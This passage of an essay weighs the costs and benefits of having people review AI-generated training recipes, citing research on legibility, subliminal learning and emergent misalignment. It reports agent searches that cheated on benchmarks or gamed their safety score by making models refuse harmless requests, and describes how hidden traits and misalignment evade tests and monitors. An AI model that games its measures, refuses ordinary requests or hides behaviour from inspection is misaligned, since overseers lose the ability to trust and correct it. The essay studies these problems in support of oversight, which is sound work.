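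The third cost is delay, since rivals keep working while reviewers read. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The capabilities index published by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, offers a rough way to price such a wait. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a complete standstill would cost

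14 × 60/365 ≈ 2.3 points for 60 days

14 × 90/365 ≈ 3.5 points for 90 days

For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 16 days earlier. If AI-driven research doubled the rate of improvement, the same waits would mean losing 4.6 and 6.9 points.

A developer could still make progress during the wait, because its researchers could keep using the previous model, but the wait would recur with every new generation. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the overall delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, a 60-day wait postponed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days.

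Amodei proposes a waiting period after a model finishes training, during which the developer is limited in what it can use the model for, whereas a recipe review would happen before training starts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists this speed limit as a separate principle from testing and auditing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It bars the company from using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones, but doesn't require anyone to read a recipe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and considers it hopelessly short.

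A recipe review might take much less than 60 days. A week would be enough to read Claude Sonnet 5's small post-training dataset, for instance, and a seven-day hold amounts to about 0.3 points of progress at Epoch's trend. Reviewers could also start reading while the last experiments were running. The forfeited share excludes delay because it compares recipes at equal compute, regardless of date, so a developer would have to count delay separately.

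### Searching with and without the requirement

Researchers could directly measure the share of improvement that a readability requirement forfeits by running the same search twice, with the same agents, starting recipe and total compute. In one version, the agents could submit anything that trains a better model, including trained networks. In the other, they would have to give reasons that people could test, and reviewers could reject a recipe whose reasons failed. The researchers would then use the best recipe from each version to train a larger model, and compare the two models on tests that neither search had used. They would need to repeat the experiment several times, because the differences between good recipes are often about as large as the noise.

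No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fully measured the effect of a readability requirement. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had to write a paper before every training run, but that study doesn't show how well they would have done without the papers.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRAPO*, come closest for model training. BRAPO is a team of language-model agents that improves a program when each full test is expensive. In every round, each agent states a hypothesis about what is holding back the best program so far, names a measurement that would refute it, and forecasts how various changes would score. The system freezes these forecasts, runs cheap pilot experiments, and adjusts its confidence in each hypothesis with Bayes' rule:

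new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the hypothesis gave to the pilot results

Suppose two hypotheses start with a weight of 45 per cent each, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to explanations nobody has proposed yet. If the observed results had a probability of 0.4 under the first hypothesis, 0.1 under the second and 0.05 under the unproposed explanations, the new weights are 78, 20 and 2 per cent. A reviewer could see from this record which explanation the results favoured and what it had predicted.

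One task was to train a small language model on Wikipedia text with a fixed amount of compute. After ten full tests, BRAPO reached 1.548 bits per byte (lower is better), and a version that stated no hypotheses reached 1.606. On another task, training a simulated robot to run, BRAPO scored 93.5 and the other version scored 88.8, where 100 matches a strong existing method. If requiring testable reasons produced these gains, the forfeited share would be negative. But BRAPO also ran pilot experiments, which the other version did not, so it used more compute, and the pilots might account for its whole lead. Yu and colleagues also ran each version only three times on each task, and nobody checked whether a person would find the hypotheses convincing.

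Smith (2026), an independent researcher, ran a cleaner comparison in *The Little Scientist* and got a less encouraging result, though not on training recipes. Smith built an agent that wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before each change, the agent had to write down a hypothesis, a result that would prove it wrong, and a numerical prediction. Afterwards it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the outcome. Smith expected these steps to help, registered a plan to test them, and then removed them one at a time and all together, running each version ten times.

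On the score it was trying to raise, the agent averaged 0.794 with every step in place, 0.846 without them, and 0.890 with a bare prompt that contained little more than the problem and the agent's last attempt. Measured from each version's own starting point, the full procedure made 30 per cent as much progress as the bare prompt. It also did worse than asking the same language model for 15 fresh programs and keeping the best, while using seven to eight times as many tokens.

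However, the difference disappeared on real genomic data that the agents hadn't been optimising for, where the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877 and the best from the bare prompt scored 0.874. Much of the bare prompt's extra progress had apparently come from exploiting quirks of the practice test. The forfeited share was therefore 70 per cent on the practice test and about zero on the real data, and a developer should care more about the second figure.

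Every version of Smith's agent wrote readable programs, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of writing out reasons but not those of giving up opaque components. The agent also ran on GLM-4.7, a model well behind the best of 2026. The reasons it wrote weren't very reliable. Depending on the version, results fell within the agent's predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and most of the others were worse than predicted.

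Research on control programs gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by giving up neural networks. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model wrote a 59-line program to land a simulated spacecraft. The program succeeded 70 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a neural network trained with PPO, but the network earned a higher average reward because the program either landed well or failed completely. Which was better depends on how much a developer minds a crash. *EliteTable* (2026), which describes another system that searches for control programs, warns that people may not understand a program even when they can see its source code, and calls for properly matched comparisons with neural training.

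Reading takes time as well. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes a program that controls a metal-rolling process, and an expert can check each of the program's decisions against the principles of metallurgy. But a search produces dozens of such programs, too many to inspect by hand. Reviewing training recipes would be easier, since only the recipe the developer wants to run needs a full review.

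### The price of checkable solutions

Researchers have measured more carefully how much accuracy is lost by requiring legibility in written solutions to math problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a language model only to get the right answers to grade-school problems. The model became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. When people had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with the original model's.

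The team then trained the model in a game with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, the prover, played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role it earned a reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution, and in the sneaky role when the verifier accepted an incorrect one. The team retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the process for several rounds.

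By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the model had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the team calls a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60 and 80 per cent respectively.

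Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. Since they also report the accuracy of the untrained model, it is possible to calculate a forfeited share for each method:

| Training | Accuracy | Gain over the untrained model | Forfeited share |
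|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | | |
| Right answers only | 57.0% | 47.4 points | 0, by definition |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 12.7 points | 73% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% | 47.3 points | Less than 1% |

Requiring that a small model be able to check the solution removed either most of the gain or almost none of it, depending on how the researchers met the requirement. The comparison is limited because the models were small and old, the second method trained an extra model, and Kim and Lee never asked people whether the translated solutions were easier to follow. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done so badly because the model was given no space to reason before writing its proof.

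A developer could try the same division of labour on training recipes, with one agent searching freely and another rewriting what it finds. This should work for a tangled piece of code or an unexplained data mixture. A network that selects documents is harder to translate. Rewriting the working of a mathematics problem leaves the answer unchanged, but here the network itself is what the developer wants to run. The translator would have to find a different selector that performs equally well, as researchers did when they turned small opaque update rules into formulas.

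### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether a model must be less accurate for people to understand it. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

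Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that this conflict is often a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as age or income. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three short rules was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

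Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr later proposed an explanation. Collect every model that does almost as well as the best one:

loss of the model ≤ lowest loss + ε

This collection is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. When the set is large, many quite different models fit the data about equally well, and at least one is more likely to be simple. Researchers have since written programs that list every nearly optimal small decision tree for a dataset, so a person can choose among them.

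The usual reply is that tables are the easy case. For images, speech and text, deep networks are far more accurate than any readable model. Rudin's group responded with an image network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the bird with parts of the network's training pictures. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a picture could alter which parts the network treated as similar, so its explanations could mislead. Rudin also accepts that building a good interpretable model can take a lot of computation and expertise, so requiring readability can again mean a longer search.

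Most parts of a training recipe look more like the tables. Many data mixtures and learning rates score within the noise of the best one, so at least one of them is probably easy to read and explain. But the learned update rules with twenty inputs look more like the image networks, since attempts to replace one with a readable formula failed. A developer who swaps one recipe for another with the same loss may also get a model that behaves differently.

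### A scheduling rule that engineers could read

Google has had to choose between a readable rule and a neural network to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. The rule is a program produced by AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to alter programs and an automatic test to pick out the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

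The problem is that a machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the reverse, and nobody can use what remains. Suppose a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory. The rule gives that machine the score

score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

and prefers machines with higher scores. The last two terms do the least damage when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. A job that takes half of each scores −3. One that takes 80 per cent of the processors and 20 per cent of the memory scores −5.25, because it would leave plenty of memory with few processors to use it.

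In its AlphaEvolve white paper, Google DeepMind says it chose this rule over deep reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. By this account, readability did not reduce performance here. However, the company published no score for the alternative, and the rule has only two inputs, which makes it an easy case.

AlphaEvolve has also improved training. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The improvement was in code, and engineers can test the code's speed and output before a training run, so a review requirement would hardly have threatened this gain.

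### Finding a proof first and explaining it later

Mathematicians sometimes get a result from a machine and make sense of it afterwards. In 1996 a theorem-proving program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, after about eight days of computation. The proof was short, but its formulas were long and gave little idea of why it worked. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a reworked version that was much easier to follow. Explanations can come faster. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record from 1969. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had a version that didn't need complex numbers.

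Developers could treat training recipes in the same way, letting agents search without restriction and simplifying the winner before anyone uses it, but a simplified recipe is harder to check than a simplified proof. A proof is correct no matter where it came from, and a program can check each step without an explanation of why the argument works. If somebody simplifies the proof, the program can check it again. A recipe is a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer who simplifies one needs more training runs to find out whether it has kept the gain. Waiting for an explanation is also much safer in mathematics. Nobody came to harm in the two years before Dahn's version appeared, but if a training run goes badly, an explanation that arrives afterward is too late to prevent it.

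### If the costs grow

A defender of the objection can accept that review adds little burden today but argue that this won't last. Agents still rely mostly on techniques that people invented, so it makes sense that people can follow their recipes. More capable agents may work with concepts that people don't have, and a readable version of their recipes would then leave out whatever made them good.

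The prover-verifier experiments give this reply some support. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's compute, but became unstable and produced poor solutions when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues say that badly chosen settings might be to blame, but suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. Human reviewers could also end up unable to check a model's work.

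Forfeiting even a modest share of each generation's gain adds up over time. In the invented example, each unrestricted recipe multiplied the value of a developer's compute by 1.5, and each reviewable one, which forfeited 20 per cent of that gain, by 1.4. After five generations, a rival that ignored the requirement would get 41 per cent more out of the same hardware, a lead of slightly less than one generation. If the forfeited share were 80 per cent, each reviewable recipe would multiply the value of compute by only 1.1, and the rival would get 4.7 times as much.

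If only one developer accepted the requirement, it would bear all of that loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. That argument is about slowing down in general, but a review requirement with a large forfeited share would slow a country down in much the same way.

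This is the objection's best reply, and nothing measured so far can rule it out. But it is mainly an argument against one developer adopting the requirement alone. If every leading developer had to follow the same rule, each would lose some progress, but none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The reply also depends on agents improving faster at finding strange recipes than at explaining them. Kim and Lee's translator and the update rules that a language model wrote in plain words give some reason to doubt that, though both involved small problems. Developers could test it by repeating the search with and without the requirement for each new generation of agents and checking whether the forfeited share rises.

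## What a review catches, and reviewing the search instead of its result

### What a reader can find

A developer should accept the costs of review only if reading a recipe catches problems that tests of the finished model would miss. A careful reader can find at least four:

- The objective is wrong. If the developer wanted correct answers and the recipe rewards answers that users like, the mistake is visible in the code that computes the reward.
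- The data come from a forbidden source, such as the outputs of a model that the developer has not cleared for this use.
- The training data contain test questions or close copies of them.
- The code does something other than what its description says.

A reader can find these problems by comparing the recipe with a rule or with its own description, without predicting how the model will behave. Reading has its clearest advantage over testing when test questions have leaked into the training data, because the leak inflates the test results.

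AI systems can do some of this checking. In Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment researchers, a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data in any form, or that took training data from the agent or from a larger model. Approval covered only the exact code the monitor had read, so an agent that edited its code needed a new approval. The evaluator did not score unapproved code.

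After the runs, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) as cheating, and they reported none of the 39 as successes. The monitor that scanned for cheating also read the agents' reasoning, which a recipe doesn't include, so this figure doesn't measure what recipe review would catch. The agents also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might have been harder to catch.

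### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A recipe can pass all four checks and still produce a model nobody expected. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an example they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers. They trained a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When they asked the student to name its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

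In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 lists for each teacher, and a reviewer who read them all would have found only numbers. Yet the students named a cat in 42 per cent of answers about an animal they loved, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. When the teacher was instructed to hate cats, the figure was still 39 per cent, so these students had picked up the topic more than the attitude, though the attitude did carry over for the colour crimson. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's own.

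Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. If the student and the teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* and produce the effect with seven new kinds of task.

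Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile, though. They trained their students with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that precedes each conversation. Before training, the model named a wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when tested without one.

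Amjith and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't contradict this, and it is unclear whether developers who train all of a model's weights need to worry. Recipes written by agents may be more exposed. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74 per cent of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs, and both agent-written papers they published as examples used LoRA.

One useful clue in a recipe is where the data came from. A reviewer can ask whether the model that wrote the data started from the same weights as the model that will be trained on that data. If so, the reviewer should find out what instructions and training the first model had, since reading the data won't show this.

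### Narrow training with broad effects

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The headline rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

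A security engineer reviewing the data would have noticed the flaws, and most developers would then have thrown the data out, even if nobody had predicted the effect. But other data that cause the problem are harder to spot. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer would need to know a good deal about each subject to catch it.

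A dataset can be harmful even when every example in it is innocuous. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier experiments with such datasets, including ones made up of statements of aesthetic preference. The form of the data can matter as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected web documents about villains and domination. Training on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

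Whether a model becomes misaligned can also depend on how long it is trained. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, compared each with a twin trained on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. Only two models became misaligned both times. In one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, by which point the model had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task. Across all affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared kept an average of 93 per cent of what the model would have learned. A reviewer who saw "40 steps" in the recipe would have had no reason to object.

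Common remedies can hide the problem from tests. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment they could measure. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used many more in *Conditional misalignment* and tested the models with prompts that resembled the original bad data. Even after 10,000 harmless examples, a model trained on insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

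Mixing the harmless examples in from the start had a similar result. When 20 per cent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary test questions. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3 per cent. A developer who tested the finished model with only standard questions would have considered it safe. In this case reading the recipe had an advantage over testing alone, because a reader could have seen the insecure code and known which prompts to try.

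### Reading and understanding

One conclusion is that review protects the developer less than its supporters hope. This strengthens the objection, because even a small share isn't worth forfeiting for little protection. A supporter of review could answer that reading a recipe isn't enough to understand it, and that the developer should do more checking.

The supporter's answer seems closer to the truth. Nobody expected a reader to predict everything about a trained model, which is the most demanding of the four grades of reviewability. The surprises also came from data that people could read, and an unreadable recipe would have left reviewers with even fewer clues. But the answer means that review takes more resources, since the additional checks require short training runs and tools for examining a model's internals.

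Some of these tools already work on small problems. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o, which they call a toxic persona, that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Sometimes this happened before the misalignment showed in the model's answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training can help predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from the changes to its weights.

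Egan and colleagues can look for a trait without knowing what it is. They have one suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare the changes to the weights. Skills should vary from dataset to dataset, while a trait that the teacher puts into everything should stay about the same. In the simplest case, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Here is an example with invented numbers:

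| Direction in the weights | Change after datasets A, B and C | Average | Variance | Average ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill | 8, 2, 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| A hidden trait | 1.1, 1.1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

The skill accounts for most of the average change, but the trait stands out after the division. The researchers can then push the model's weights further in that direction and see which topics start to appear in its output. In their tests, this revealed the animal that the teacher model favored. The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result.

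A developer could run such checks after a short trial and before the main run, but the trial might need a large model. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a trial on a smaller model could have missed it. Other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models with other data. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues think it strengthens a villainous character the model can already play, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that it may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. Until researchers settle this, a reviewer can't know which short trials would be enough.

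### Reviewing the search

As a compromise, a developer could use a recipe that nobody can read if reviewers checked the search procedure that produced it. People still write that procedure under Sutton's advice to build in only the methods that discover. The table shows the four things reviewers would need to look at, both for a searched data mixture and for a learned selector like DataRater, which scores documents by how much they help a model learn.

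| What to check | Searched data mixture | Learned data selector |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average bits per byte on chosen tests | Loss on chosen held-out documents |
| Allowed space | Any shares of a few named sources | Any way of scoring the documents in a fixed collection |
| Limits | No source repeated more than four times | Largest fraction it may discard; no repeats |
| Evaluator | A program that the search can't edit | The same, plus documents that played no part in training the selector |

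For the mixture, take the earlier invented example of web text, code and mathematics, in which a limit of four passes caps code at 60 per cent and mathematics at 20 per cent. The allowed mixtures then form a region with four corners:

- 100 per cent web text
- 40 per cent web text and 60 per cent code
- 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent mathematics
- 20 per cent web text, 60 per cent code and 20 per cent mathematics

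A reviewer could train a small model at each of the four corners of the search space and look for anything alarming. If all four are acceptable, a model trained on a mixture between those corners probably will be too, though this isn't guaranteed. The reviewer could then approve the search before it runs.

Reviewing the search instead of its result saves time when the datasets change and the developer repeats the search, because one approval could cover every later search that uses the same sources and stays within the same limits. New sources would need a new review. For a single search, it saves almost no time here, because the result is only three numbers.

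For the selector, nobody can read the result, so the compromise matters more. The allowed space is also vastly larger. A selector that keeps half of a million documents can do so in more ways than a 300,000-digit number could count, and no reviewer can test the corners of that. But a reviewer can still work out the worst that the selector could do with a known kind of harmful document. If it can't repeat documents, then

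largest possible share after selection = share before selection ÷ fraction of documents kept

Suppose 1.25 per cent of the collection is insecure code. DataRater discarded 75 per cent of the Pile, and a selector that discarded that much but kept all the insecure code would raise its share to 5 per cent. On the well-cleaned version of C4, DataRater discarded only 10 per cent, which would limit the share to about 1.4 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5 per cent was enough to cause hidden misalignment in their fine-tuning experiments, so a cautious reviewer might insist on a tighter limit on how much a selector can discard. That would sacrifice some of DataRater's savings, which were largest where it discarded the most.

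This calculation covers only harms that somebody has thought to measure in the collection. It would not protect against the number lists, which no filter for harmful content would have flagged.

The evaluator needs as much care as the limits. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* states that "the environment must own the metric." In its image task, a script outside the agents' control measured training time, so a recipe could not report its own. The researchers later checked whether the agents' edits had touched the evaluator. They found no such edits in the two tasks with a full record of edits, and for the third they had to inspect archived copies of the code.

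Reviewing only the search works badly when agents may rewrite the whole recipe. The search can then produce any program that runs, including one that plants a hidden aim, so approving the search amounts to approving anything. Somebody has to read the result instead, which is possible because the result is code. A difficulty remains if that code trains a network like DiscoRL and uses it to update the model. A developer could require agents to declare any such network as a separate search, with its own objective and limits, but nobody seems to have tried this.

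### When a search exploits its measure

If a search exploits a flaw in its measure, the problem could go unnoticed if nobody reads the result. For example, in one experiment by Chen and colleagues, 12 agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten dimensions at once. Another model audited each attempt in conversation. The score was the share of dimensions that improved, multiplied by the typical size of the improvement, so a model scored 100 only if it was perfect on all ten.

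A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues expected this and set a limit on needless refusals in advance. The highest-scoring attempt, at 48.02, far exceeded the limit. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.61, and every attempt that scored between the two also refused too much. In all, 69 of the 73 rejected attempts failed this check. In a second experiment, with a 72-billion-parameter model, 84 of 90 rejections involved needless refusals.

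If the reviewers had approved only the score, the search would have returned a model that was much less willing to help with ordinary requests. The example supports the objection to unread results, because the measure was flawed, and also the case for reviewing the search, because a limit that people had set beforehand caught the flaw. But the limit worked because refusal is a well-known shortcut. If a search found a shortcut that nobody had thought of, a person reading the result might have the best chance of noticing it, just as they would easily notice training data full of refusals.

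Searches also produce results that barely meet their limits. The winning attempt passed the refusal check by the narrowest possible margin, and only because the check allowed for statistical error. A reviewer should therefore set limits with room to spare. It also helps to keep a test that the search never uses, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments.

The rejected model was safer than the winner on nine of the ten dimensions, so it wasn't simply a fake. Using the limit meant giving up some safety to keep the model useful. Whether that was a good trade depends on what the developer wants, and people had to decide that before the search began.

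### Doing the research together

In both forms of review, people inspect work that AI systems have done. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) at Meta propose a closer arrangement, in which developers build AI systems that do research jointly with people, from choosing the problem to designing experiments and analysing errors. They argue that this would be faster than letting AI systems improve themselves alone, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer the work at every step.

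Someone who helped design a recipe would already know the reasons for most of it, so a separate review could be short, avoiding much of the delay. The proposal is a position paper, though, and reports no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research.

A defender of the objection can reply that people would slow the agents down and add little. Chen and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since human ideas didn't improve the agents' final scores, even when five agents each started from a different idea. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, so their argument about speed may eventually stop holding.

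The evidence does not fully support this reply. The people in that study handed over a written idea and took no further part, so they hardly collaborated with the agents. The human ideas also did no measurable harm, so if the result carries over, a developer could let people set the direction without lowering the final score. The agents also relied on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in one run on sycophancy, the share of the safety gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. One run is weak evidence, but it fits the view that agents still benefit from other researchers' work.

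The safety argument doesn't depend on people making the research faster. If agents eventually do better work alone, a developer that chooses joint research will give up some progress in return for understanding, much as it does with a review requirement. How much it gives up would then depend on how much of the work people insist on following.

### Guiding what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a different route to understanding. The company studies the internal workings of neural networks and wants to use what it learns to guide training as it happens. The essay cites emergent misalignment as a reason, because it is hard to anticipate everything a dataset will teach.

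One of Goodfire's examples is a model that trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire breaks each update into parts, uses automatic labels to identify the parts that concern pirate speech, and tries to keep only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate parts doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this, but so far they mostly control fairly simple behavior.

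The essay claims that this approach is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson". Goodfire wants to spend more computation on each update, with AI systems reading the labels and deciding what the model should learn, and it expects the method to improve as computation grows. It doesn't want to write networks by hand or build in rules of thumb.

A defender of the objection could reply that Sutton's point about the complexity of minds also counts against the labels, since "pirate speech" is a simple way to think about part of a mind. If the labels leave out most of what a network learns, a method that relies on them will eventually limit the network, as hand-designed features did in computer vision. Goodfire admits that its current tools miss much of the structure inside networks, and that the meaning of each part can drift during training.

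Goodfire's claim is plausible if the labels come from a learned system that keeps improving, but much less plausible if people have to supply or correct them. Choosing what a model keeps is also a different kind of human input from those Sutton criticised. Telling a model to learn mathematics without the pirate style sets a goal, and every search needs someone to set one. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training models of increasing size with and without this guidance and checking whether the guided ones fall behind.

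The method could show a reviewer what a model is learning from a dataset when reading the data can't. It would do this only during training, so it could supplement a check before the run but not replace it. Using the same tools to guide training and to inspect the finished model also creates a new risk, because the model may learn to pass the inspection while keeping the unwanted behavior. Goodfire suggests using different tools for training and testing, just as a good search keeps a test where its agents can't access it.
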